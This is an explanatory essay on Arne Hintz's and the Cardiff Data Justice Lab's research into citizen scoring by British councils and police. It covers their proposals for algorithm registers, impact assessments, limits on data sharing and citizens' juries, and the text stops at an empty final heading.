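# Arne Hintz's policy proposals for governing data and automated decision-making

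## Who Arne Hintz is and what problem his proposals address

Arne Hintz is a media and policy scholar at Cardiff University who studies what governments do with data about their citizens. With colleagues at the university's Data Justice Lab, which he co-directs, he has examined how British councils and police forces use software to profile and score people. He argues that the public should have a say in whether and how this software is used. His proposals include public disclosure of such systems, citizens' juries and changes in the law. Most of them come from joint research, and he usually writes with co-authors.

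Hintz came to the subject through media policy and activism. His Cardiff University staff profile, *Dr Arne Hintz*, lists a master's degree in international political economy from Warwick, a doctorate in political science from Hamburg, and posts in Budapest and Montreal before he joined Cardiff in 2012. He also volunteered with community radio stations and advised the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. From 2014 to 2016 he led a project on surveillance and citizenship in Britain after Edward Snowden leaked details of mass data collection by intelligence agencies.

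That project contributed to the book *Digital citizenship in a datafied society* (2018), which examines what citizenship means when states and companies can monitor and sort people through the data they leave behind. Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen doubt that individuals can protect themselves with privacy software, because this leaves each person to fend off systems that few people understand. They want a collective response that connects concerns about surveillance with older struggles over inequality. In a review of the same title, Gangneux (2019) found the case compelling but wanted more detail on what such an approach involves and how to apply it. Much of Hintz's later policy work reads as an answer to that criticism.

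The Data Justice Lab opened in March 2017 with Hintz, Lina Dencik and Joanna Redden as its directors. In Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017), Hintz said its questions would include how data-driven processes affect particular communities and "what can we do about it?"

### Four terms

Datafication means turning people's behaviour and circumstances into data that an organisation can collect, combine and analyse. A missed school day or a late council tax payment becomes a database entry, and software can then search many such entries for patterns.

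Data justice is the study of how data systems affect social justice, especially for disadvantaged groups. In *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2023) add that political and economic conditions in turn shape how institutions use data. For example, Hintz (2025) notes in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* that governments use these systems to detect benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. That choice of target could raise a question of justice even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

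Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to influence one that an official then makes. Nearly everything the Cardiff researchers found in British councils was of the second kind.

Citizen scoring is the Lab's term for government use of data analytics to categorise, assess and predict individuals or populations. The most similar commercial practice is credit scoring, but citizen scoring includes categories and rankings as well as numerical scores.

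### The 2018 study of British public services

The main evidence for the problem comes from *Data Scores as Governance*, a report that Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Harry Warne published through the Lab in November 2018. The four also described the research in a journal article, *The ‘golden view’* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019). They sent 423 freedom of information requests to local authorities and their partner agencies, asking which data systems these bodies used and for what. (British law obliges public bodies to answer such requests, with exceptions.) They then studied six systems closely and interviewed 17 public-sector workers who managed, built or used them. They also held ten interviews with civil society groups, including the human rights organisation Liberty, Disabled People Against the Cuts and the British Association of Social Workers.

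The six systems, as the researchers found them in 2018, had little in common beyond the pooling of records:

| System | Data it combined | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol, Integrated Analytical Hub | 35 data sets on social issues, including school attendance, domestic abuse and mental health problems in the family | A score for every child and young person in the area, showing the likelihood of becoming a victim of exploitation |
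| Hackney, Early Help Profiling System | Similar data on families | Risk profiles, sent to case workers once a family crossed a set threshold |
| Avon and Somerset Police, Qlik Sense | Police records and some data from other agencies | A ranking of all offenders and victims as high, medium or low risk |
| Camden, Resident Index | Council tax, benefits, housing, library, parking, school and social services records | A score for how likely it was that two records concerned the same person, used to spot fraud |
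| Manchester, Research and Intelligence Database | Similar data on families | Identifiable records of people receiving support and of the networks around them |
| Kent, Integrated Dataset | Records from 250 health and social care providers, and from the fire service | Data with the identities masked, for planning services across the population |

A manager in Camden said the aim of such pooling was to get "the golden view" of citizens, a phrase the article took as its title. The table also shows why one label for all six systems can mislead. Kent's system did not score people, and Camden's scored the match between records, while Bristol, Hackney and the police force used theirs to predict what might happen to people or what they might do.

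The team's most widely repeated figure was 53, the number of councils it identified as using predictive analytics. Dencik and colleagues point out that predictive analytics does not always lead to citizen scoring, and their published list supports this. It includes general-purpose charting and mapping software, and the entries for Bournemouth include two programs that control traffic lights. By contrast, 19 of the councils used risk based verification, software that scores benefit claims by risk of fraud or error to decide how closely staff check each one. In an article for a general audience on the website Bot Populi, the Lab described all 53 as applying data analytics to sensitive matters such as fraud, policing and the welfare of children, but the list does not support that for every council. The Lab also thought it highly likely that the search had missed some systems, so the true number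 of councils scoring citizens could be higher or lower than 53.

The requests were part of the problem. In her review of the report, *Data scores as governance*, Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, noted that 403 of the 423 requests used general wording to cover many kinds of system. Some authorities refused them because they did not understand what "data analytics" meant, or because collecting the material would cost too much. Wieringa also objected that the report did not distinguish councils that have no such system from councils that cannot say whether they have one, which are very different findings.

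Wieringa gives the study's response rate as 24 per cent, while Dencik and colleagues count 328 responses to 423 requests, or 78 per cent. The two figures probably measure different things. Wieringa puts another 55 per cent of requests in a group where the authority reported no system or no available information, which brings the total to 79 per cent. If that is the explanation, nearly four in five authorities replied, but only about one in four gave an informative answer. The study is therefore good evidence that these systems existed in many places, but weak evidence of how common they were.

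### What the researchers found inside the councils

The finding that councils had no common standards is better supported, because it comes from comparing the cases directly. Manchester asked people for consent before putting their data into its system, but Hackney did not, because it thought asking would make its system less effective. Dencik and colleagues found no standard procedure for introducing, discussing or auditing such systems, and councils said they lacked the money to evaluate them.

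Money was also the main reason for adopting these data systems. Central government had cut its funding of English local authorities by up to 60 per cent since 2010, and interviewees across the six cases described the systems as a way to cope with the cuts. A developer who worked for Avon and Somerset Police called the technology "a strategic imperative" for any organisation facing cuts. In the university's announcement *Will algorithms predict your future?* (2018), Redden said that councils had adopted the systems in response to austerity "in most cases". This evidence comes from interviews at six sites, and nobody surveyed the motives of all 53 councils. The interviews also showed that agencies linked databases partly because several notorious cases, including the deaths of the children Victoria Climbié and Baby P, had left them open to the charge that they held warning signs and failed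 to share them.

Many councils bought their systems from private companies. Xantura supplied Hackney's profiling system, and the credit agencies Experian and CallCredit sold tools that sort households by demographic type. The Lab objected on Bot Populi that the algorithms in such products are trade secrets, which puts them beyond public scrutiny, and that the staff who operate them often understand them poorly. These objections apply more to bought systems than to those councils build themselves. Wieringa pointed out that Bristol built its own system and so kept control of how it worked, and that Camden could see and adjust the data model in a product it had bought from IBM. She also noted that Bristol's model still often stayed hidden from the public.

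In all six cases, people who had a score could not find out what it was, how the system had produced it or how to question it. But officials did not make decisions on the score alone in any of the cases, a point managers stressed repeatedly. One manager in Bristol said that the "computer provides advice and guidance to the professional", who then adds their own judgement.

How reassuring that is depends on what busy officials do when they see a high score. A coordinator at Avon and Somerset Police described checking high scores and sometimes finding bad data behind them, as when the system rated someone high risk because of an old link to a murder inquiry that had since cleared them. But a police inspector complained that some colleagues would still treat the system's output as an instruction, and a Bristol developer admitted that "we can't control what people do" with it. Psychologists call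 the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement automation bias. The study shows that people inside these organisations worried about it, but cannot show how often it happened. Wieringa made a related criticism, that the report concentrated on developers, analysts and managers and included little about end users, the social workers and officers who receive the scores and decide whether to act on them.

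In the university's announcement at the time, Hintz said that the research showed how far "our data is being used to decide how we are treated by public services". The word "decide" goes further than the evidence, and "inform" would have been safer.

### From the findings to the case for reform

Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) built on these findings to make an argument about democracy in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*. They write that public bodies classify citizens by criteria citizens cannot see, with consequences they do not know about and no open way to seek redress. As this profiling continues, they see "a power shift from citizens to the state". The people are supposed to be sovereign in a democracy, they argue, but they know little about how they are treated and have little say in it.

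The idea is older than the 2018 study. The claim that datafication "empowers the state" was already in the 2018 book, and the line appears in lecture slides from the University of Oslo. Hintz has since repeated the argument under his own name in *Towards Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (2021), where he wrote that citizens become "infinitely knowable" while having little ability to challenge the use of their data.

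For the six cases, the study supports the claim that people could not see how the authorities assessed them. Extending this claim to the whole public sector is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one for 2018. If three quarters of authorities told researchers nothing informative, even though the researchers had a legal right to ask, a resident had little chance of finding out more.

The claim that people cannot object is only partly supported. The researchers established that nobody could question a score, but not that people had no way to contest the decision an official then made. Whether they could contest it depends on the service. Still, someone who does not know that a score influenced a decision can hardly dispute the score when they appeal.

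The shift of power is an interpretation, because the study describes a single moment rather than a change over time. The study also contains little evidence about outcomes. Interviewees often could not say how their systems had led to any concrete action, and Dencik and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to doubt the promised benefits. The lack of evidence also leaves the harms unmeasured. Civil society groups spoke of stigma and of systems that single out the poor, for instance by treating time spent on benefits as a sign of risk. These are serious concerns from organisations that know the people affected, but the researchers did not interview those people as a separate group.

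The state may not gain all the power that citizens lose. Dencik and colleagues warn that public agencies can become locked in to outside suppliers as their own expertise declines, and that frontline professionals lose authority to the software. A council that cannot explain its own fraud scores has also given up some control. "From citizens to the institutions that hold the data, public and private" would fit the findings better than "to the state", though it is less memorable.

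The case for reform rests on a political premise that a survey of councils cannot establish. Local officials who spoke to the researchers saw themselves as weighing privacy against vulnerable people's right to protection. Someone could accept every finding in the study and still conclude that councils should score children more thoroughly, provided they did it accurately. Hintz and his colleagues disagree because they believe people should help make the rules their government uses to sort them. On that view, accurate scoring is not enough, even with a well-meaning official at the end of the process.

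The premise is reasonable, but it leaves open how much has to change. Published criteria and a right to see one's score would address the complaint about secrecy without giving citizens any new power over whether a council buys the system. The Lab had already gone further on Bot Populi, where it called for "new forms of participation and civic control", and by 2025 Hintz was arguing that governing AI must involve "the democratisation of governance itself".

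## Disclosure, impact assessment and limits on data sharing

### A public register of systems

The simplest proposal is in *Data scores as governance*, where Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Warne recommended that government bodies compile and maintain a database of the data analytics systems used across local and central government. The idea came from their own difficulties with freedom of information law. A council can refuse a request that would cost it more than £450 to answer, or about 18 hours of staff time. Councils that did so often explained how many departments they would have to consult, which suggests they had no list of their own.

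A list of this kind becomes a transparency register if it is public and gives each system's purpose, data and supplier. The four authors did not design a register entry, but their letter to councils listed what they thought an authority could release without harming a supplier's business: that a system exists, its purpose, the tasks contracted out, the types of data it uses and how the authority shares that data. None of this requires releasing source code or personal records.

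In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had made a narrower proposal. Its report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, called on the government to "produce, maintain and publish a list" of algorithms with significant impacts in central government. The Lab wanted to include the rest of the public sector, a large addition because councils ran most of the systems it had studied. Dencik and colleagues reported in June 2019 that no list had appeared. They describe the committee's recommendation as covering local government too, but the wording they had quoted in 2018 does not. In February 2020 a member of the House of Lords was still asking for a register, along with compulsory bias testing and audit, according to Hansard (2020), the official record of debates.

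The Lab meanwhile built a substitute for a register, a searchable website called the Data Scores Investigation Tool. When Wieringa reviewed it in early 2019, it held more than 5,300 documents from government websites, newspapers and replies to information requests. She thought it very valuable, but found that users could not combine search terms or easily download a set of results. A more basic limitation was that a document could mention a system the council no longer used, and the Lab had no power to make councils correct the record.

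Without official figures, people can give outsiders' estimates more authority than they were meant to have. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness told a committee that to their knowledge nobody held central data on public-sector algorithms, then gave the Lab's 2018 result as 53 out of 96 local authorities. The 96 is probably the number of requests, out of 423, that had produced any information, so the fraction doesn't show how common the systems were.

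The government's own disclosure scheme is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template first published in November 2021. Each record has a short plain-language description of a tool and a longer part covering its owner, supplier, data, human oversight and known risks. In February 2024 the government required central departments to use the standard for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Compliance was slow, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The 2024 requirement left out councils, so it was closer to the MPs' recommendation than to the Lab's. It would not cover most of the systems in the Lab's study.

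Even a complete register might do little for the people the systems score. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that disclosure about AI tends to be too technical for the public to follow and gives them no way to change anything. They draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where the information is available, and effective transparency, where somebody can understand and use it. By their own standard, information should relate to people's lives, support action and be technically possible to produce. A register entry in plain English might meet the first and third conditions, but publishing it does not by itself support action. The 2018 report already included the caveat that a citizen's knowledge "does not necessarily lead to effective remedy".

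A case in The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) suggests what a register could and could not do. After a man assaulted a 14-year-old boy outside his school, the police referred the boy to social services as being at risk of exploitation. His mother asked the council what it held about him. The council first wanted the boy to send his consent from his school email account, then released some information about the incident but nothing on how his data appeared in its systems. With the newspaper's help, she has since sent more specific requests to the council and the police. With a register, she could have known from the outset which systems to ask about, but she would still have had to find out what they held on her son and whether any of them had influenced the referral.

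The objection is therefore right about individuals but too pessimistic about registers as a whole. Much of the evidence that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite concerns explanations of how models work, which are harder to use than a list of what exists. Journalists, lawyers and councillors can also read a register and act on behalf of the people in the database. The Cable learned only through a freedom of information disclosure that Bristol had shut down two of its predictive models in May 2023. An up-to-date register would have made that public at the time.

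### Assessing a system before use

An impact assessment is a written study of a system's likely effects on people, completed before the system is used. The Lab's general request asked councils for any they had, and only three of the 85 successful replies included one. This count probably understates how many existed, because many replies ignored parts of the request and the team lacked the resources to follow up.

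Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Warne described the problem here much more fully than the remedy. They wanted comprehensive evaluation of what happens to people after a system scores them, and the option to refuse a system or choose a solution that does not rely on data. But their discussion of audits and evaluation does not settle who should assess a system, at what stage, or who could stop it. Others had trouble with the same questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transparency mechanisms explainer* (2020) linked the difficulty of identifying the right bodies to the complexity of the systems. Watkins and co-authors (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, saw the method as still new and thought it did not need a universal form. Some flexibility is sensible, but if the duty is vague, a council could meet it with a document that changes nothing.

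Bristol's Integrated Analytical Hub shows why an impact assessment has to cover more than a model's accuracy. Every week, its staff measured the model's precision (the share of flagged children who belonged to the target group) and recall (the share of the target group that it flagged). If the combined figure fell below a threshold, they received an alert to rebuild the model. But nobody had evaluated how the scores changed frontline staff's decisions, consulted the families or measured whether early help worked. Yet by 2018 the council had used high scores to allocate 243 cases to key workers in a year.

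Other problems could easily fail to show up in a weekly accuracy figure. The model counted signs of trouble, such as absence from school, but not protective factors, such as a strong network of relatives. One data scientist worried about feedback loops, in which a high score might prompt a call to the police and that contact would then raise the score.

Outside scrutiny came later, when the government's advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reported in 2021 that the way the database flagged people's profiles could lead to bias or indirect discrimination. It urged the council to start deliberating with local communities. In May 2023, after an independent review, the council closed its models for sexual and criminal exploitation as "not fit for operational use". It had used the sexual exploitation model since at least 2018. The council's verdict is strong evidence for assessing models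 before using them, though it does not establish that the sexual exploitation model harmed any child.

For the Lab's proposal to work, someone other than the team that builds or buys a system should probably assess it before the council signs a contract or switches it on. Data protection law already requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but it leaves the assessment to them. The assessor would need either the power to stop the system or a guarantee that whoever holds that power will respond publicly to the assessment.

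A single assessment would not be enough either. In the foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), the operators of OneView, a local data platform, defend data-driven services as vital. They also say they have since bought the platform again by a different method and changed the business case, so the documents the report discusses are out of date. An assessment of the original system would now be out of date too.

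### Limits on combining data

Under the principle of purpose limitation, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Civil society groups told the Lab they wanted this applied strictly, because they saw the use of data beyond its intended purpose as a central problem. The Lab was more cautious. Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Warne called legal restrictions on collecting and analysing citizens' data essential, but accepted that sharing data across departments can be useful. They wrote only that stricter purpose limits "deserve careful attention".

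The Bristol case shows why they hesitated. The council wanted to find children at risk of sexual exploitation before the harm occurred. Its analysts took the confirmed victims of the previous two or three years, identified what distinguished them from other young people, and scored every young person in the database from 0 to 100 by similarity to that group. The analysts needed records on other children as well as victims, and no single service had enough, since schools record absences while the police record domestic abuse. Staff also used the pooled records without any prediction, to see which agencies were already working with a family.

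But the same design means the council holds sensitive records about many families in order to find a few children. In The Bristol Cable (2021), the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the database covered at least 170,000 people from 54,000 families. It estimated that this included around three in five of the city's families with children. The council relied on its statutory duties rather than on consent. An essay in *Education Data Futures* objects to such arrangements more generally because parents have no process for agreeing to them and no register in which to look them up.

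Combining data also spreads mistakes. Some of the arrest records in Bristol contained false names and wrong dates of birth. The hub's staff could see such errors but could not correct them, because other departments owned the original systems.

The purpose of the database has also shifted. Bristol first pooled the records for Troubled Families, a national programme for households with problems such as unemployment and truancy. It then used them to predict exploitation, and in 2023 it launched an app that gives schools and social workers access to them. According to The Bristol Cable, the app generates risk scores from information such as exclusions, free school meals and mental health support. Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, said that the council now uses predictive analytics only to identify young people at risk of being out of education, work and training.

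The council could plausibly describe each of these uses as safeguarding, and so as compatible with the previous one. If the stated purpose is that broad, the limit prevents very little. A stricter rule would name the specific use and require new approval for any other.

Kent's dataset contains less identifying detail. It links people's records through an encrypted version of their NHS number, and replaces dates of birth with ages in years and postcodes with areas of about 1,500 residents. Planners can follow how people move between hospitals, doctors and social care without knowing who they are. This works well for deciding where to put services, but a social worker cannot use it to find a child who needs help. That requires identifying the child, and the council has to decide how many other families' records it is willing to combine to do this.

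Impact assessment alone will not settle that question. When Bristol closed its two exploitation models, it kept the database they used, which now covers 55,000 families.

### Risk based verification as a test case

The software that councils use to check benefit claims is a useful test of all three proposals because it is much more ordinary than a system for predicting child exploitation. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recommended that councils use risk based verification for housing benefit and council tax benefit. Its guidance suggested sorting claims into three groups. Low-risk claimants might only have to prove their identity, medium-risk claimants would supply original documents as before, and high-risk claimants could face extra paperwork, a credit check or a home visit.

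Hintz and colleagues interviewed six staff at five councils for their 2022 report and examined other councils' published policies. Chichester's 2017 policy associated having a passport with low risk and put claims from people in work, including the self-employed, in the high-risk group. Chichester's software, from the company Xantura, used about 50 variables. The researchers could not establish how it weighed them, and the council staff they interviewed did not fully understand how such software worked.

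None of the six councils had consulted the public or civil society groups about the system, though one had considered doing so and decided against it. Most saw the software as a mundane back-office tool, but one interviewee feared that people who knew about it might "try to skew the system". Six interviews cannot establish what every council did, but the answers were consistent.

Claimants could have learned from a register that the software existed, who supplied it and what kinds of data it used. Someone whose claim had stalled could then have asked whether the council had classed it as high-risk. The DWP had instructed councils not to publish their policies because the risk categories were sensitive, but several did so anyway. That sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold the exact weights and thresholds, which a fraudster could exploit, but not to hide the system altogether. However, a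 register would not have revealed the supplier's algorithm, and the Recording Standard's 2024 requirement would not have applied to the councils, even though the idea came from a central department.

Limits on data sharing would probably have changed less, because checking a claim is close to the purpose for which the claimant supplied the information, and interviewees said that the risk scores stayed within the verification process. The limits might have made more difference to the supplier, Xantura, since they would at least have required someone to justify using one council's data for another's checks. Xantura said that its model used data from a wide range of local authorities, so records from one council could help determine how closely another checked its claimants.

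An assessment before use might have prevented the most trouble. North Tyneside dropped its system after it wrongly rated low-risk claims as high risk and caused delays, usually for reasons that staff could not establish. Bristol used the software from 2014 to 2020 before concluding that it had identified "very few fraudulent cases" and had not delivered the expected savings. A trial with a sample of old claims could have revealed both kinds of failure. One council ran a trial before deployment and postponed the system for several years because of the result.

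The value of an impact assessment would depend largely on what the assessor had to examine. Some councils already carried out risk and equality assessments, and one interviewee said that external auditors looked first for a written policy that followed the DWP's guidelines. A council could pass that check even if its software sent the wrong people for extra scrutiny. Hintz and colleagues also found that elected councillors seemed to have the final say on whether to adopt the software, but might not see the details. An assessment would have given them the error rates, the length of the delays and the groups most affected before they voted.

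## Public participation in decisions about public-sector AI

Residents may learn that their council uses a scoring system, but registers, impact assessments and limits on data sharing do not give them a say in the decision to use it. Hintz has worked on this problem more than on any other. He and his colleagues propose involving the public in deciding whether a public body uses automated systems, and on what terms. Their main tool is the mini-public, a group of citizens, usually chosen by stratified lottery, who hear evidence and deliberate on a public question.

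### How a citizens' jury works

The best-known mini-public is the citizens' jury, which Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States devised in 1971. It usually has 12 to 25 members and lasts from a day to a few weekends. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

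Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that 451 people answered advertisements for the two juries. The organisers picked 18 for each city, aiming to match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' views on automation to a national survey, and interviewed them by telephone to exclude experts and anyone with a stake in the outcome. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus £25 in expenses. People had to apply, so this was not a true lottery, and nearly nine in ten jurors came through a job website. Stratifying the applicants can correct for age or education, but not for whatever led them to apply.

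The jurors spent two days with four expert witnesses. One explained the trade-off, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy and the fourth argued for explanations. Over the next two days, the jurors discussed four scenarios in small groups, and independent facilitators ran the sessions. Each scenario offered the same three imaginary AI systems, and jurors voted anonymously for one. A three-person oversight panel had reviewed the scenarios, witness briefs and presentations for bias towards either side. On the last day, the jurors answered general questions, such as whether human and AI decisions need similar explanations.

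The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group in Coventry compared a transplant patient to a lottery winner, who does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors cared more about explanations when a person could learn from the decision or when somebody might need to find a bias in the system. The offender scenario is the closest of the four to citizen scoring, and in that scenario 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation.

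The verdict had some influence. In the interim report of *Project explAIn* (2019), the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every decision, and suggested that their planned guidance could list several types for organisations to choose from. They had also put the jurors' views to three industry roundtables. According to HERC, a health data research centre, jurors and policymakers discussed how to act on the findings at a further workshop in May 2019.

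But the jurors were advising on how to explain AI decisions, and all three options in every scenario were AI systems, so they could not vote to leave the decision to a person. The ICO and the Turing Institute acknowledged that some experts think the trade-off between accuracy and explanation is artificial, but kept it because it gave jurors a clear choice.

A citizens' assembly works in much the same way but is larger, typically with 50 to 250 members, and can run for months. It costs more and tends to carry more authority, so it suits broad controversies better than local purchases. Ireland's assembly on abortion helped end a long political deadlock. In British Columbia, 160 members deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new voting system, which failed in a referendum.

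### Stronger forms of participation

In 2021, Harry Warne, Dencik and Hintz wrote *Advancing civic participation in algorithmic decision-making*, a Data Justice Lab guidebook for the public sector. They suggest a jury could decide whether to introduce a particular AI system, while an assembly could consider whether police should use facial recognition at all. They also describe several options that go further than a one-off event.

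The authors compare them using the "ladder of participation" that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Its lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials manage the public instead of listening to it. The middle rungs are informing, consultation and placation, and the top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2021) adapts the ladder to data, drawing on more than 100 case studies.

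Juries can sit at different levels of the ladder. The 2019 juries were a thorough form of consultation. In the Forest of Dean, health authorities asked a jury of 18 residents to choose between three locations for a new hospital, and based their decision on the jury's choice. That is closer to partnership, although the authorities had set the three options.

The first of the stronger options is a permanent citizens' assembly to scrutinise automated decision-making and AI across the public sector. Because the assembly would outlast any single project, it could review a system again after a council had started using it. It would reach the rung of partnership only if public bodies had to negotiate with it, since scrutiny alone does not oblige them to change anything. The few precedents are fragile. In 2019 Madrid set up a body of 49 randomly selected residents to review city policies, but it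 did not survive a change of government. The Brussels regional parliament allows committees of 36 to 45 citizens and 12 to 15 politicians. The two groups vote separately because citizens cannot officially vote in a parliament.

The guidebook's second option, community control of surveillance technology, comes from a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union. Under its model law, police must report what surveillance technology they use, and the elected city council decides whether they may use it. A community advisory committee gives the council principles for these decisions. Warne, Dencik and Hintz counted at least 15 jurisdictions, with more than 14 million residents, that had adopted such laws since 2016. The name "community control" overstates residents' power, because they only advise the council. On Arnstein's ladder, the committee is at placation or perhaps partnership. The practical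 advantage of these laws is that police need permission before they use the technology, which a report from a citizens' jury cannot guarantee.

The boldest proposal applies participatory budgeting to procurement. In participatory budgeting, residents develop ideas for spending part of a public budget and vote on which to fund. Before buying a new data system, the authority would tell residents the system's purpose, which suppliers were available and what each would charge. The ballot would include a solution that does not use technology. If the vote were binding, residents would have delegated power.

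Hintz and his co-authors warned in 2022 that without that last option, a public vote could become a choice between companies selling the same facial recognition software. They had also found no case of participatory budgeting applied to data or AI. A vote alone does not ensure that people have weighed the evidence, so a council might do better to let a jury examine the options and publish its reasons before residents vote.

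### What the organisers of mini-publics reported

For their 2022 report, Hintz and colleagues interviewed 13 experts and practitioners who had experience running participatory events. Most were confident that people without technical training could deal with questions about data and AI. One suggested breaking technical issues into smaller pieces. Others said the technical details were often not the main point, because a discussion of health data, for example, is largely about health care.

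The organisers of such events were the most enthusiastic about them, but they also had a stake in their success. The researchers did not independently measure how much participants understood. The 2019 juries provide some evidence of understanding, because their members distinguished between the four scenarios and gave reasons for treating them differently, which is hard to do without following the argument.

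Interviewees also reported that mini-publics tend to have the most direct effect on policy when they have a narrow remit. An official can act on an answer about a particular hospital more easily than on a general statement about fairness. The drawback is that whoever commissions the event chooses the question. Several events on data took the importance of data or AI as given and covered only how far its use should go. Some organisers said their goal was to build public trust or maintain public confidence, which suggests they hoped for a favourable answer.

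Hintz and colleagues warn of participation-washing, in which an authority consults the public to legitimise a decision that the consultation cannot change. An interviewee from the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the remedy was to consult people before the authority has decided. Another, from the participation charity Involve, said that nobody should commission a consultation without knowing who would listen to the result.

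A jury can be asked a narrow question and still be free to reject a system. "How should this council make its benefit scoring fair?" presupposes that the council will score claims. The jury could instead be asked "Should this council score claims, or check them another way?", which is just as specific but allows it to reject scoring. An independent oversight panel could insist on the second wording if it had authority over the question as well as the briefing materials.

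New York's experience shows that a list of public events is not enough to judge a participation process. Warne, Dencik and Hintz included the city's task force on automated decision systems among their examples, noting that it held seven public forums. According to the 2022 report, many people criticised the process heavily, including some participants, and one group published a rival "shadow report". The city has since adopted *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance*, written by its technology office (NYC OTI) and in effect since 15 December 2025.

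### Facial recognition in Wales, London and Scotland

Between 2019 and 2021, Hintz and colleagues also studied how much say the public had over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. In Wales and London they found no effective way for the public to influence its use.

South Wales Police listed 69 deployments of facial recognition, including at sports matches, concerts and a protest. The force held open days and let people look inside the vans it used. This counts as "informing" on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and the researchers did not think it gave people an adequate chance to scrutinise the technology. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told them that the force put off her request to observe a deployment, then offered her an air show. She had wanted to see a more representative event, such as a rugby match or a concert. An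 ethics committee discussed the technology in some depth, but mostly in private.

In London, the Metropolitan Police began trials of live facial recognition in August 2016 but published no detailed information about them until July 2018, after five had taken place. Its "community impact assessments" drew on police statistics and intelligence, and nobody asked local people for their views. By 2020 the force was using the technology regularly.

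In Scotland, by contrast, a parliamentary committee found in 2020 that there was "no justifiable basis" for Police Scotland to invest in live facial recognition, which the force was not using at the time. Scotland also created a Biometrics Commissioner, whose duties include raising public awareness and preparing a code of practice. The Scottish Government drafted an outline of the code after recommendations from an independent advisory group, which had consulted several rights organisations. Matthew Rice of the Open Rights Group recalled that Big Brother Watch gave evidence to the Scottish committee, although apparently no parliamentary committee had ever asked it to do so for England and Wales.

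Hintz and colleagues found little direct involvement by ordinary citizens in Scotland either. Most of the consultation took place online, where a small number of politically active people can dominate. The researchers attribute Scotland's more cautious policy to high-profile interventions and a habit of consulting experts and campaigners, and do not treat it as proof that public participation leads to caution. Timing probably mattered too, because Scottish politicians examined the technology before their police had started to use it, whereas South Wales Police had received £800,000 from the Home Office for it in 2016–17.

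The comparison is therefore good evidence for early and open scrutiny, but little evidence about mini-publics. The authors recommended that all three places give a representative sample of the population real power to change the course of policy, which none of them had tried. The decision in Scotland was also not necessarily final. William Webster, an academic at Stirling University, expected closer scrutiny of facial recognition but did not rule out its use.

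### Who takes part and who pays

Random selection gives everyone a similar chance of taking part, but automated systems affect some groups more than others. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have, on average, about one member on a jury of 18. If that person drops out or feels unable to speak, the jury loses the group's experience.

The practitioners disagreed about what to do. An interviewee from Citizens' Juries, the company that ran the 2019 juries, thought a jury could not realistically represent every point of view. Shared Future, another organiser of mini-publics, selects members at random but also recruits extra members from groups that are usually absent. Jersey went further in 2018, when it set up a panel on how to remember the abuse of children in its care system and gave priority to people who had suffered it.

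Consulting a cross-section of the public and consulting the people a system affects are both defensible, because they serve different purposes. Everyone has an interest in whether police scan faces in public, so a cross-section makes sense for that question. When a local council scores benefit claims, claimants know things about the effects that most jurors do not. The Ada Lovelace Institute combined the two approaches in its work on biometrics, convening a broadly representative council and holding separate workshops with disabled people, LGBTQI people and people from minority ethnic backgrounds. It is then difficult to decide how much weight to give each group's conclusions, particularly if they conflict.

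Cost is a more basic obstacle. Payments and expenses for the 36 jurors in 2019 came to £18,900, excluding facilitators, recruitment and a venue. At the same rate, these would come to £52,500 for an assembly of 100 people. Warne, Dencik and Hintz reply that involving citizens improves decisions and builds trust, and that public bodies can use existing staff and facilities. This is reasonable for an occasional decision with serious consequences, but much less convincing for every piece of software a council buys, especially since many councils adopted these systems to save money. A single jury could instead set conditions for a class of systems, such as those that score families, and several councils could share the cost.

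Funding a citizens' jury does not give it any power. Hintz and colleagues state that mini-publics do not transfer decision-making to citizens. One interviewee, from University College Dublin, described a government that picked the recommendations it liked and rejected or almost entirely ignored some reports. If authorities had to reply publicly to each recommendation, this would be harder to do quietly, though they could still say no.

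### Dialogues since 2025

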